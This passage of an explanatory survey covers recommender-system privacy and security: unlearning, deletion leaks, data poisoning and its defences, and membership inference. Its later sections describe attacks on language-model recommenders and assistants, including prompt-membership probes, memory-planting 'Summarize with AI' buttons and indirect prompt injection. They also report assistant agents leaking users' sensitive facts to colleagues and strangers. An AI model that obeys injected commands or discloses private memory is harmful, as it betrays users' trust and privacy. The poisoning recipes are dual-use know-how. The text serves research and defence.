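Grouping customers by similarity also makes it harder to claim that the unlearning is exact. Dev's purchases helped decide which customers were grouped together, so if the shop keeps the same groups after deleting his data, they may still slightly reflect it. Random groups avoid this problem because they don't depend on purchases.

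### Traces in other people's embeddings

Approximate methods start from the trained model and try to reverse the effect of the deleted data, which is hard because the effect has spread to other parts of the model. In the opening example of the four-customer shop, Ben's rating moved the novel's embedding from (1, 2) to (1.025, 2.1). Chloe had also rated the novel, and the model had predicted her 4 stars exactly. With the novel's new embedding, the model predicted 4.15. With the same step size and no penalty, the next update moved Chloe's embedding from (2, 1) to about (1.985, 0.968).

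Suppose Ben asks the shop to delete his data. The shop removes his row and moves the novel back to (1, 2), but Chloe's embedding still reflects his rating and will influence the embeddings of the tent and the poems the next time the model trains on her ratings of them.

One family of methods estimates the whole effect with influence functions. If training has reached its minimum, the correction for one deleted record is approximately

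new parameters = old parameters + H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the deleted record's loss, and H describes how the gradient of the loss on the remaining records changes with each parameter. H accounts for indirect effects such as the one on Chloe, but it has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a million products and 64 numbers per product, H would have about four quadrillion entries.

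Practical methods therefore take shortcuts. SCIF, from *Selective and Collaborative Influence Function for Efficient Recommendation Unlearning* (2023), updates only some of the parameters. Another method, GIF, treats customers and products as a network and updates only those within a set distance of the deleted data. If the limit includes the novel and Chloe but excludes the tent, any effect the deleted data had on the tent remains. According to *Obliviate* (2026), IFRU makes a fuller calculation and comes close to matching retraining, but it uses a lot of memory and needs slow, repeated computation.

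Other methods fine-tune the model, for example by continuing to train it on the remaining data. Three that Lubitzsch and colleagues tested came from a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. One first adds random noise to the parameters, another resets selected parameters to the values they had before training, and a third trains the model to give uninformative outputs for the deleted records. None of these steps traces which parts of the model Ben's data influenced.

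### Do unlearned recommenders still reveal deleted data?

In *ERASE*, Lubitzsch and colleagues tested seven approximate unlearning methods on nine recommenders and nine datasets. They used a sequence of small deletion requests, as a real service would receive, whereas earlier tests often deleted up to 5% of the data at once. Some methods matched retraining in some settings, but results varied widely between datasets and types of model. Repeated deletions exposed weaknesses in the general-purpose methods, especially on sequential recommenders. Methods designed for recommenders were more reliable.

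One test covers sensitive products. For example, people recovering from alcohol addiction might ask a shop to forget their alcohol purchases. The test measures the share of them who still see alcohol in their top-K lists after unlearning and compares it with the share after retraining. If the shares are 15% and 12%, unlearning is three percentage points worse.

This measures something users care about, but it's a poor measure of privacy. If only 2% saw alcohol after unlearning, the method would score better than retraining without the purchases, even though its model would differ more from the retrained one. An unusual lack of alcohol recommendations might also help an attacker identify the people who asked for unlearning.

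Lubitzsch and colleagues decided against using membership attacks to measure unlearning. A successful attack shows that unlearning failed, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the attack was weak. Another method is to compare the model's parameters with those of a retrained model. A small difference suggests that unlearning worked, but a large one is little evidence that it failed, because two models trained on the same data can also differ a lot.

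*Pre-training for Recommendation Unlearning* (2025) tests whether someone could infer deleted interactions from the embeddings. One of its measures divides the average probability the model gives to deleted interactions by the average for pairs that never occurred. Even a model retrained without the deleted interactions often wouldn't produce a ratio near 1, which seems to indicate perfect forgetting. In the RecLiRA example, models that never trained on Dev's stove still gave it a probability of about 85%, because campers buy stoves. An average can also hide a few deleted purchases that are still easy to infer.

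In *Explain, Then Forget*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a shop that rents its recommender from another company and can't change the parameters. The model's owner calculates how much each past purchase contributes to each recommendation by finding the smallest reduction in the customer's history that would push the recommended item off the list. If a customer asks the shop to forget a tent purchase, the shop lowers the scores of items that the purchase helped to recommend.

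In the researchers' tests on three public datasets, this was about as effective as full retraining and needed much less computation.

The method may be useful for its main purpose, which is to stop accidental clicks and outdated interests from affecting recommendations. As a privacy measure, it only hides the data. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so an insider or a thief with the model can extract as much as before. It also adjusts only Dev's own list, so his tent purchase still affects everyone else's recommendations.

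### Leaks caused by deletion

Deleting a record from a recommender can itself expose that record. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024) warns that attackers could exploit differences between the model's parameters before and after the deletion.

In the small shop, deleting Ben's rating moves the novel's embedding by (−0.025, −0.1), which is −0.05 times Ben's own embedding of (0.5, 2). An observer with both versions of the novel's embedding can conclude that the missing rating came from someone who likes reading much more than the outdoors. If only one customer fits that description, the observer can identify Ben.

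Public lists can leak in the same way. If Dev has the record of his diabetes book purchase deleted, the book drops back down the lists for his bat detector, kayak and accordion. An observer who missed the purchase gets another chance to detect it, and may guess that Dev considered it sensitive.

A membership attacker can also learn more from two versions of the model than from one. Dev's taste for camping raises the predicted probability of a stove in both versions, so it explains little of any difference between them. If the probability falls from 95% to 85% after his request, that is evidence that the shop trained on the purchase.

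Exact unlearning doesn't prevent this leak and may make it clearer, because the second model contains none of Dev's data. Partial retraining can also help the attacker: if only one of RecEraser's eight recommenders changes, the attacker can tell which group the deleted customer belonged to.

An operator can make the comparison harder by combining many deletions with new data in one update and by restricting access to old versions of the model. Waiting to combine deletions keeps the deleted data in use for longer, which may conflict with legal rights to erasure. Differential privacy gives a firmer limit. If the shop trains both versions independently with ε = 1 at the user level, the composition rule limits what anyone can learn about Dev from the pair to a total ε of 2.

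## Manipulating recommendations with fake data

Some attackers want to change what people see, usually to sell something, whereas most of those in earlier sections wanted to learn what someone had bought. On many services, a few accounts are enough. Data poisoning means inserting false training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) uses a broader definition that includes interfering with the training process itself, which is possible in federated learning.

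### Where marketing ends and poisoning begins

Suppose a company wants Dev's shop to recommend its torch. If it advertises and people click, the clicks are genuine interactions and the recommender is right to learn from them. If it pays for fake reviews, it deceives the people who read them, but the recommendations change only if the recommender also trains on the ratings or the text. If the torch's fans agree to buy one on the same day, the sales data will look odd but still be true. Poisoning requires data that is false about what people do or want, such as purchases by customers who don't exist. (False facts planted in an AI assistant's memory can skew recommendations too, but without any training.)

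A dispute about Twitter shows how hard this line can be to draw. Record CVE-2023-29218 in NIST's National Vulnerability Database describes how accounts coordinated to unfollow, mute, block and report a target account, which lowered its reputation score in Twitter's recommendation algorithm. According to the record, people exploited this in March and April 2023. NIST scored it as an attack that needs no special access and has a high impact on availability, presumably because the target's posts stop reaching people.

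Twitter replied that this was not a vulnerability because it had chosen to let users send these signals and to let the signals affect ranking. MITRE, which manages the CVE list, marked the record "disputed" that June.

Twitter's argument is good when the signals are sincere. If thousands of people block a spammer, the ranking should reflect it, and discussing the blocks first doesn't make them false. The counterargument is that the algorithm also treats a block as evidence about what other people want to see, and a group can supply that evidence insincerely. One test is whether its members would still have blocked the account if blocking affected only their own feeds. If not, the blocks are false data, even though they come from real people.

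Twitter can't observe motives, so it can't apply this test directly. It could give less weight to sudden blocks from accounts that had never come across the target, but it would then react more slowly to genuine abuse.

### How thirteen accounts can change a list

The tent's page in Dev's shop shows three related products. The shop ranks them by cosine similarity, calculated as in the diabetes book example. The tent has 100 buyers and the torch has four, none of whom bought the tent. The attacker opens 13 accounts and buys the tent and the torch with each.

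| Product | Buyers | Of whom bought the tent | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove | 64 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Rucksack | 81 | 36 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Torch | 4 → 17 | 0 → 13 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Lantern | 49 | 21 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The torch takes the lantern's place, so everyone who looks at the tent now sees the torch. With 20 accounts it would pass the rucksack, and with 29 it would top the list. The torch's unpopularity helps the attacker, because the formula divides by the number of buyers. If the torch already had 400 buyers, none of whom owned the tent, the attacker would need 65 accounts to reach third place.

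These numbers depend on how many people bought the products, not on how many customers the shop has. Papers usually state the size of an attack as a percentage of all users, which can make an attack on one list look harder than it is.

If each fake account also buys a popular stove and a popular rucksack, the torch may appear on those products' pages too. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) describes this as a bandwagon attack, in which fake users interact with the target item and with popular ones. In a random attack, they choose the other items at random.

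### The attacker's optimisation problem

Fixed recipes like these take no account of how the recommender learns. Newer attacks search for the set of fake data F that solves

maximise over F: share of targeted users with the target item in their top-K list, under parameters θ*(F)

where θ*(F) = the parameters that minimise the training loss on the real data plus F

and F contains no more fake users than the attacker can afford.

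The second line is the defender's own training. Every change to F changes the trained model, so the attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. An outsider has neither the model nor all the data, so the usual solution is a loop around a surrogate, a local stand-in for the target:

1. Train the surrogate on whatever real data is public, plus the current fake data.
2. Measure how highly it ranks the target item for the intended users.
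3. Work out which changes to the fake data would raise that ranking.
4. Make the changes and repeat, then enter the final data through fake accounts on the real service.

An item is either on a list or not, so list membership gives step 3 little guidance about small changes. Attackers therefore usually maximise a smoother measure, such as the target's predicted score relative to the scores of the items currently on the list.

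Optimisation can make poisoning attacks on sequential recommenders much more effective. In *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) promoted an unpopular item in Amazon beauty data, using one fake user for every 100 real ones. A bandwagon attack put the item in the top 10 for 0.03% of users, while their optimised attack did so for 4.3%. The surrogate model used to design the optimised attack was trained on only a tenth of the real interactions.

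The attack also tries to keep each user's preferred items near the top, so that the operator doesn't notice a fall in quality. The recommender's hit ratio for real preferences fell from 7.7% to 7.3%. A random attack lowered it by as much, so this is weak evidence that the optimised attack is harder to notice.

### Tests on live services

Yang and Gong (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed", which an attacker can manipulate with fake page views instead of fake purchases. Their software opened the target item's page and another item's page one after the other in the same browser session. They used an optimisation method to choose which items to pair with the target and how many fake visits to make for each pair.

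They tested this for three weeks on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, with 20 items to promote and 20 to demote on each. They used one computer and a VPN subscription of about $10 a month to vary its internet address. On YouTube, the computer injected about 2,400 pairs of visits every 12 hours and let each video play for about three minutes.

Each promoted video ended up, on average, in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos, which together had over 600,000 views. The researchers succeeded in entering more than half of the lists they targeted. They avoided videos with over 10,000 views because these needed more fake visits than they could supply. Demoting a video took more visits than promoting one, since several other videos have to rise to push it off a list.

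The effects elsewhere were smaller but still clear. A Yelp restaurant appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 20 others, and a LinkedIn profile gained about 15 appearances. Some entries on Yelp lists never moved, perhaps because businesses had paid for them. The attacks slightly changed what real users saw, which the researchers tried to limit by keeping the attacks small and reporting them to the companies.

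This is the best evidence that poisoning works outside the laboratory, but it describes the services as they were almost a decade ago. Jajodia and co-authors studied another attack on YouTube, Yelp, Taobao and the 360 App market. An attacker who can alter an unencrypted web page on its way to someone's browser can make that browser visit a chosen item, so the visits come from real people's accounts.

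### Attacks with very few accounts

More recent attacks are better optimised, but researchers have tested them only offline, on public datasets. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aimed to show that poisoning can work with fake accounts equal to 0.1% or even 0.05% of a platform's users, rather than the 1% or more that sceptics have long said it takes.

IndirectAD promotes the target through a trigger item, which is easier to recommend to the intended users. Few campers will want an accordion, for example, but many might want a headlamp. The fake profiles promote the headlamp to campers and also contain the accordion, so the recommender learns to associate the two. To choose the trigger, the attacker uses a surrogate model, takes one optimisation step towards promoting each candidate, and picks the item that responds most. Checking 20,679 books took about 3.4 hours, but checking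 only the 500 most popular took eight minutes and kept over 95% of the effect.

*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* presents RAGAN, a different approach in which a language model writes a review to go with each fake rating. A generator creates the fake profiles, a surrogate recommender scores their effect, and a detector tries to distinguish them from real ones. The generator then learns to increase that effect and evade the detector.

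The table shows the share of targeted users who had the promoted item in their recommendations.

| Attack | Data | Fake accounts | List length | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndirectAD | Amazon books, 21,965 users | 10 | 20 | 0% | 1.1% |
| IndirectAD | Steam games, 31,971 users | 15 | 20 | 0% | 0.8% |
| IndirectAD | MovieLens-1M, 6,040 users | 3 | 20 | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| RAGAN | Amazon musical instruments, 1,429 users | 7 | 10 | 0% | 33% |
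| RAGAN | Yelp, 1,599 users | 8 | 10 | 0% | 8.4% |

(These IndirectAD results are for a fake-user share of 0.1%, counted against the half of the users whose data the attacker had.)

The IndirectAD results are less alarming than "effective with 0.05%" sounds. The figures for books are all multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that the ten accounts reached about 12 people in a group of 1,050 with similar tastes, and that five accounts reached about four. The film results are close to noise, because the share without any attack was 5.4% in one run and 5.8% in another. But an earlier attack with the same ten accounts reached nobody on the book data, so the trigger does help.

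RAGAN's results are much stronger, but the datasets are tiny and the recommender in those two rows uses review text, so fake text can influence it directly. With 3% fake profiles, RAGAN also worked on recommenders that use only ratings. On the instruments data, it got the target into 42% of the lists produced by neural collaborative filtering, compared with 15% for a random attack.

Neither paper shows what would happen on a commercial platform. Mao and colleagues say theirs doesn't test account checks, bot detection or fraud analysis. If the required percentage of accounts stays constant, attacks also become harder as platforms grow, since 0.05% of LinkedIn's members is 600,000 accounts. The tent example suggests that the percentage may not stay constant for a single list.

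### Malicious devices in federated training

In federated learning, an attacker who controls a device doesn't have to invent purchases. The device can send the server any update it likes.

*Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that targets one group of people, for example to promote health supplements to older users. The attacker picks products that the group tends to buy, such as medicines and walking sticks. Each malicious device makes up two sets of user embeddings, one that fits those products and one that fits different customers, and pushes the sets apart. It then calculates and uploads a change to the supplement's embedding that raises the supplement's score for the first set and lowers it for the second.

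In simulations on three datasets, the attack worked well on the chosen group even when only 0.1% of users were malicious, and it had little effect on everyone else. An operator who monitors average recommendations across all users could easily miss it.

One defence is robust aggregation, in which the server replaces the average of the updates with a statistic less sensitive to extreme values, such as the median. Suppose four honest devices want to change a number in the tent's embedding by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, and a malicious one sends 1.00. The average is 0.216, but the median is 0.02, the same as it would be without the malicious update.

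The median fails for obscure items because few honest devices update them. If three malicious devices and one honest one update the supplement's embedding, the attacker controls the median. An attacker who knows the rule can also keep each false update within the normal range and repeat it over many rounds. Yan and colleagues report that their attack still worked well against mainstream defences.

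### Raising the cost of false data

The simplest defence is to count only interactions that are expensive or laborious to fake. Yang and Gong left purchase-based lists out of their live tests because buying the items would have been too expensive. Registration was a weaker barrier. Yang and Gong opened ten eBay accounts by hand because the site seemed to give more weight to registered users, and they used five real people's accounts on LinkedIn because it asked for detailed personal information.

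An attacker can recover much of the money spent on fake purchases. For example, a seller who wants a shop to recommend its torch to people buying tents can have fake customers buy both. The seller gets back most of the money spent on the torches and can return the tents for a refund. The shop should therefore leave each purchase out of its product similarity table until the return period ends, although its recommendations will then be slower to reflect changes in demand.

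Hiding information makes attackers waste effort. In Yang and Gong's simulations, replacing exact view counts with ranges 2,000 views wide cut the effect of their attack by about 40%. Users lose little from this change, but a patient attacker can still estimate popularity from other public data, such as the number of reviews, as Yang and Gong did on eBay and Yelp.

### Detecting odd profiles

Simple attacks leave patterns that a classifier can find, such as thirteen new customers all buying the same tent and torch. But an attacker who uses optimisation to design the fake data can also optimise it to evade the classifier.

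Mao and colleagues tested IndirectAD against a detector that measures how unusual the item pairs in each profile are. When every fake profile contained both the trigger and the target, the detector's AUC was 0.72, so on average 28% of genuine customers looked more suspicious than a fake one. The shop therefore couldn't block the fakes without blocking many real people. When only 30% of the fake profiles contained the pair, the AUC fell to 0.61, but the attack's reach also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40% of users.

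The paper also reports that an established detector's AUC never exceeded 0.22. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the detector consistently rated the fakes as less suspicious than real customers, so reversing its scores would give an AUC of at least 0.78. An operator who noticed this could use the reversed scores, at least until the attacker changed the profiles again.

The evidence that RAGAN is hard to detect consists mainly of natural-sounding reviews and plots in which fake profiles overlap with real ones. The plots use the attack's own detector, which the generator was trained to fool, so they show little about how well an independent detector would work.

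### Training that tolerates false data

Adversarial training prepares the model for interference by adding some during training:

minimise over θ: the largest value of loss(θ + Δ), over all changes Δ no longer than a limit η

At each training step, the computer finds the small change to the embeddings that would most harm the recommendations, then adjusts the parameters so that the model performs well despite it. This makes the model less sensitive to small changes, including those that fake profiles cause.

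A larger η gives more protection but makes recommendations less accurate. *Improving the Shortest Plank* points out that an attack may affect only a minority of users, and that using the same small Δ for everyone gives vulnerable users too little protection. It proposes adjusting the training to each user's vulnerability. An attacker can respond by training the surrogate in the same way, so that the fake data works despite the defence. Mao and colleagues did not test IndirectAD against adversarial training.

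### Certified limits on fake users

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, offer a guarantee that holds however cleverly the attacker chooses the fake ratings. PORE works by voting:

1. Draw a random sample of s users and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Repeat this many times.
3. Let each recommender vote for items for the users in its sample.
4. Show each user the N items with the most votes.

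A few fake users can't get into every sample. If a service has 6,040 real users and each recommender learns from a sample of 500, ten fake users leave about 42% of the samples untouched, and fifty leave about 1%. With samples of 100, ten fake users would leave about 85% untouched, but each recommender would learn from fewer people.

PORE uses the vote counts to calculate a number r for each user. If there are at most e fake users, at least r of the N items the user would have seen without them stay on the list. The same method can guarantee that the list includes a minimum number of items the user likes.

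Without an attack, recommendation quality hardly suffered. On MovieLens-1M, the share of top-10 recommendations that users liked fell from 27.0% to 26.3% with an item-to-item recommender and rose from 32.4% to 36.3% with another common method. The main drawback is the computation required, because the researchers normally trained 100,000 small recommenders to get good guarantees. They trained only 1,000 on a dataset of ten million ratings, where each takes longer to train.

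The guarantee limits how much an attacker can damage a list, but someone who wants to promote a torch needs only one place on it. Even if r is 9 out of 10, the torch can take the tenth place. Jia and colleagues leave a limit on promotion to future work. The calculation also needs data free of fake users, which an established shop may not have. If the attacker opens enough accounts, r can fall to zero.

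### Fake users who extract secrets

Attackers can also use poisoning to spy on users. Hidano, Murakami and colleagues (2020), in *Exposing Private User Behaviors of Collaborative Filtering via Model Inversion Techniques*, used fake users to reveal real users' past behaviour. Calandrino and colleagues' passive attack, by contrast, could detect only purchases made during the observation period.

An attacker chooses a sensitive item, such as a hospital, and a few harmless decoys. The attacker then submits fake ratings that link the two, so that the recommender starts to suggest the decoys to people who have been to the hospital. If a user posts a screenshot of their recommendations and it includes the decoys, the attacker can infer the visit.

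To find the best fake ratings, the attacker minimises

(distance from the decoys' new embeddings to the hospital's old one)² + (change in the hospital's embedding)² + μ × (total change in all item embeddings)²

The first term makes the decoys look like the hospital, and the second stops the hospital from moving. The third makes the attack harder to notice, and μ sets the weight of this term.

One test of the attack used the check-ins of 1,722 people in Manhattan, 18 of whom had been to a particular hospital. The decoys were a restaurant, a music venue and a bus line. With 86 fake users, the attack flagged people whose top five recommendations included all three decoys. Everyone it flagged had visited the hospital, and it found half of the 18 visitors. In a test on film ratings, 41 fake users among 814 real ones exposed about a quarter of the people who had given five stars to a film tagged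 "adultery", and 75% of the people flagged were flagged correctly.

A detector caught every fake user when the attacker ignored the risk of detection. With μ set to 10 on the check-in data, it caught about 43% of them, while precision fell to 71% and the share of visitors found fell to 23%. These figures seem to include the influence of the accounts the detector caught, so removing those accounts would probably weaken the attack further.

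The attack has demanding requirements. There were 5% as many fake users as real ones, and the attacker had access to the item embeddings and part of each target's recommendations. The attack kept some of its accuracy without the embeddings. Encrypting the training computation wouldn't prevent this or other inference attacks.

### When privacy measures help the attacker

Privacy measures can make poisoning harder or easier. Local noise makes false reports harder to detect. In the earlier example of a catalogue with 10,000 products, an honest device with ε = 1 per product reported about 2,680 purchases that never happened. A fake customer with a strange mixture of purchases wouldn't stand out among such reports.

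Local noise also magnifies false reports. To estimate the real number of buyers, the shop has to scale up the difference between the reports it receives and what noise alone would produce. An honest buyer adds one to the estimate on average. A fake device that skips the noise and always reports "bought" adds

p / (2p − 1)

where p is the probability that an honest report is correct. That is about 1.6 buyers at ε = 1 and 10.5 at ε = 0.1, so stronger privacy gives each fake device more influence.

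Secure aggregation causes a similar conflict, because a server that sees only the total of the updates can't take their median or discard outliers. Fraud detection also works best with detailed logs of devices, addresses and times, but a service may want to avoid holding that much personal data.

User-level differential privacy with central noise helps because it limits how much any one account can change what other people see. The limit weakens quickly as an attacker adds accounts, because k accounts together have a limit of k × ε. Suppose the torch would appear on the tent's page in 1% of training runs without an attack, ε is 1 and δ is negligible. An attack could then raise that probability to at most 2.7% with one fake account, 20% with three and 99.3% with five, the same limits as for a membership attack with a 1% false positive rate. A real attack may achieve much less, but the guarantee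 gives little assurance against even the smallest attacks on the book data. With ε = 0.1, five accounts could raise the probability to at most 1.6%.

Such a small epsilon makes recommendations less useful. Hidano and colleagues considered differentially private matrix factorisation as a defence against their attack, but noted that one such method needed an epsilon above 250 to give useful recommendations.

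Keeping shorter histories reduces what a thief can steal, but it can make poisoning easier because fake purchases compete with fewer real ones. If Dev's shop deleted old orders and every count in the tent example fell to a quarter, the attacker would need four accounts instead of thirteen to reach third place. But the fake purchases would also expire sooner, so the attacker would have to keep buying.

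## Recommenders and assistants built on language models

A recommender built on a language model works from text, so an attacker may be able to find private data in that text or add to it. Dev's purchase history could be in any of four places. The operator may have trained the model on it. A prompt composer may have written it into a prompt as a worked example for other customers. A retrieval step may copy it from a database into the prompt when it looks relevant. Or an assistant may hold it in persistent memory, which stores facts and preferences for use in later conversations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have such a memory, according to *PersistBench* (2026).

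The prompt may also contain text from sellers and web pages. An ordinary recommender can only use a product description as data, but a language model may follow a command hidden in the description. Prompt injection is an attack that puts such commands into a model's input text.

Leaks and manipulation can do more harm when an assistant can act as well as advise. OpenAI's Dots can connect to more than 4,000 applications, according to Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* (2026). Meta's Muse also works through accounts that people connect. It had about 600,000 daily users in the United States within weeks of its September 2026 launch, according to an estimate in Infobae's *Cuál es la diferencia entre los asistentes ChatGPT, IA Dots de OpenAI* (2026).

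### Finding a customer in the prompt

Suppose the shop's prompt contains five customers' histories, each followed by ten recommendations. An attacker knows Dev's history and the ten items the shop once recommended to him, and wants to know whether Dev is one of the five. This is membership inference applied to the prompt instead of the training data. In a 2025 study of example prompts, He and colleagues devised two attacks that need only black-box access.

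In the ItemMem attack, the attacker sends an ordinary request containing Dev's history and counts how many of the new recommendations also appeared in his earlier list. A model with Dev's example in its prompt tends to copy from it, so a high count suggests that his example is there. Thresholds of about six to ten repeated items worked best.

In the RecInertia attack, the attacker checks whether recommendations barely change when a user's history is altered. The attacker requests a list for Dev's real history, then swaps one item for something as different as possible, such as his tent for a lipstick, and requests another list. If Dev's example is in the prompt, the example tends to keep the second list close to the first. The attacker turns both lists into text embeddings and flags Dev as a member if their cosine similarity passes a threshold. Thresholds between 0.6 and 0.85 worked best.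 Swapping more items weakened the attack, perhaps because the new history then influenced the model more than the example did.

He and colleagues tested six open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 109B, Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B, and GPT-OSS in its 20B and 120B versions. They used data from MovieLens-1M, Amazon books and Amazon beauty products. ItemMem and RecInertia were the most effective attacks overall, and Llama 4 and GPT-OSS seemed more vulnerable than the older models. The older method of comparing a user's history with their recommendations performed poorly, probably because a language model, like a sequential recommender, can fit its recommendations to any history in the request.

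The models might also have seen these public datasets in their original training, which would confound the result. To check, the researchers gave three of the models all but the last of a user's interactions and asked for the missing one. The models got it right for at most 0.22% of film users and never for books or beauty products, so the signal came mainly from the prompt.

The size of the risk is less certain. He and colleagues report results for the best setting for each model and attack. They used 100 members and 100 non-members, so a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 1%. ItemMem's task may also have been easy, because a separate recommender, LightGCN, had produced the lists in the examples, and the language model was unlikely to repeat one unless it was in the prompt. If the shop's own language model had produced Dev's earlier list, it might produce much the same list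 again without that example in the prompt.

The researchers picked the examples at random, but a shop may prefer examples from customers who resemble the current one, which could make the attack more revealing. A request with Dev's history would then tend to pull his own record into the prompt, so the attack could show whether he was anywhere in the database.

The researchers tested two existing defences against people who ask a model to reveal its prompt. One instructs the model never to confirm that it has seen a particular user and to vary its recommendations. This almost completely stopped the crudest attack, which asks the model whether it has seen a user with Dev's history. It was less effective against ItemMem and RecInertia, whose requests look like ordinary customer requests, so the model has no reason to refuse them. Larger models followed the instruction better.

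The other defence is a filter. A second model checks whether the recommendations seem to come from the examples and, if so, triggers a new set. This helped on the beauty data but was unreliable elsewhere. The recommender generates the new set from the same prompt, which still contains Dev's history. A very strict filter would also stop the examples from influencing the recommendations, which is their purpose.

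### Finding a record in the fine-tuning data

Operators can also fine-tune a language model by training it further on their own data. In *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked versions of T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA3 fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a user will like a film. The attacker wants to know whether a particular record (a history, an item and an answer) was in the fine-tuning data.

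The attack uses distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", here the target:

1. The attacker gathers some records known to be members and others known to be non-members. In the tests, the attacker held 5% of all the members.
2. The student trains on the non-members, mainly to imitate the target.
3. It then trains on the known members, mainly to match their correct labels.
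4. For each record, the attacker takes the student's confidence, its loss, the entropy of its prediction (how undecided it is) and a list of 512 numbers from inside the model.
5. A simple classifier learns from these features to tell members from non-members.

The balance in steps 2 and 3 depends on a number α between 0 and 1:

non-member loss = (1 − α) × label loss + α × imitation loss

member loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × imitation loss

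A high α treats the two groups very differently, which is meant to exaggerate any difference in the target. An α of 0.9 or 1 worked best on three of the four datasets.

The table shows each attack's AUC against T5. The last column is Min-K%++, an existing attack based on the least likely words in a record.

| Data | Distillation | Shadow model | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last.FM (music) | 0.667 | 0.638 | 0.655 |
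| MovieLens (films) | 0.901 | 0.677 | 0.860 |
| Book-Crossing (books) | 0.936 | 0.554 | 0.871 |
| Delicious (bookmarks) | 0.682 | 0.518 | 0.627 |

Results on the other models varied more. With a student model from the same family, the attack on LLaMA3 had an AUC of 0.99 on films but only 0.60 on bookmarks. Against GPT-2, it reached 0.76 on films and did no better than chance on books and bookmarks.

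The high scores are also open to doubt. Nearly all the true positive rates on MovieLens are multiples of 1/80, which would fit a test on 80 members, a fifth of the 400 the attacker already held. Li and colleagues don't say whether the student had trained on those 80 records. If it had, the attack was partly detecting the student's own training data, and that part of its success wouldn't be evidence about the target. They also give no results at low false positive rates. The attack needs the target's raw output scores, so a customer who sees only "yes" or "no" couldn't run it.

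### What an assistant's memory reveals

An assistant's memory can leak private information without an attacker. Suppose Dev's assistant has stored a record of his diabetes book and a few pharmacy receipts, and a colleague who is arranging a conference writes to ask about his hotel preferences. The assistant replies that Dev would like a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. The colleague can guess that Dev has diabetes, even though the assistant didn't mention it.

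*InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers gave five current models the memories of ten invented people, with records pointing to one sensitive attribute at a time, such as pregnancy, religion or money trouble. Each model answered routine messages about travel, meals and meetings, and another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, tried to guess the attribute from the reply alone. The researchers counted only tasks that didn't require the sensitive information, and subtracted the rate of correct guesses when the memory held no sensitive records.

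In each cell of the table, the first figure is for an ordinary prompt and the second is for a prompt with an added instruction not to overshare.

| Model | Reply names the attribute | First guess is correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% → 0% | 35.8% → 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% → 0.9% | 23.5% → 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% → 0% | 16.6% → 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% → 2.9% | 53.7% → 23.9% |
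| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% → 14.7% | 59.7% → 33.4% |

The instruction nearly eliminated open disclosure in three of the models, and their replies were still adequate almost as often. It was much less effective against indirect clues. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason didn't solve the problem. Deleting the name of the condition from its memory didn't either, because a list of insulin supplies is as informative as the word "diabetes".

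These figures overstate the risk from a single message, because each case counted as a leak if any of five replies revealed the attribute. But a determined observer might learn more than these figures suggest. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier trained on one model's response patterns could infer facts in that model's memory from routine replies that looked harmless to a judge reading the text.

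Memory can also lead people to reveal more. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a simulated user talked to a support agent over many sessions. When the agent consulted its memory, it often took earlier details for granted, and the user confirmed them or let them stand, so the record became steadily more revealing. Telling the agent not to state or assume personal attributes reduced the leakage to about the level without memory, while keeping most of the improvement in answer quality that memory had brought. An instruction worked much better here than in Huang and colleagues' study, perhaps because this study measured what the record came to contain, whereas theirs tested what outsiders could infer from a reply.

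An assistant shared by several people can also leak one user's information to another. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) simulated workplace teams in 265 scenarios, using eight models with strong privacy instructions: Kimi K2.5 and K3, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-Max, Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Even when each person had a separate agent with access only to that person's data, the agents' messages exposed 10% to 34% of the facts that should have stayed hidden from a colleague.

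Adding memory increased the exposure. With GPT-5.6 Sol, combining private and shared memory raised it from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instruction. The combination also raised the share of needed facts that the agents found by 14 to 25 percentage points, so an employer has a reason to turn it on.

All of these measurements come from simulations, and evidence from real use is still anecdotal. For example, Infobae reports that a YouTuber's Muse agent offered his home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace. It also reports that Muse builds a page about each person in a user's life, including people who have never used Muse.

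### Planted preferences

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection. Direct injection changes the user's own request, while indirect injection hides commands in content the assistant reads while carrying out the request, such as a product review. Both work because the request and the content reach the model as one stream of text, and the model has no reliable way to treat only the request as an instruction.

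Companies already use direct injection for marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites open the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to favour it in future answers.

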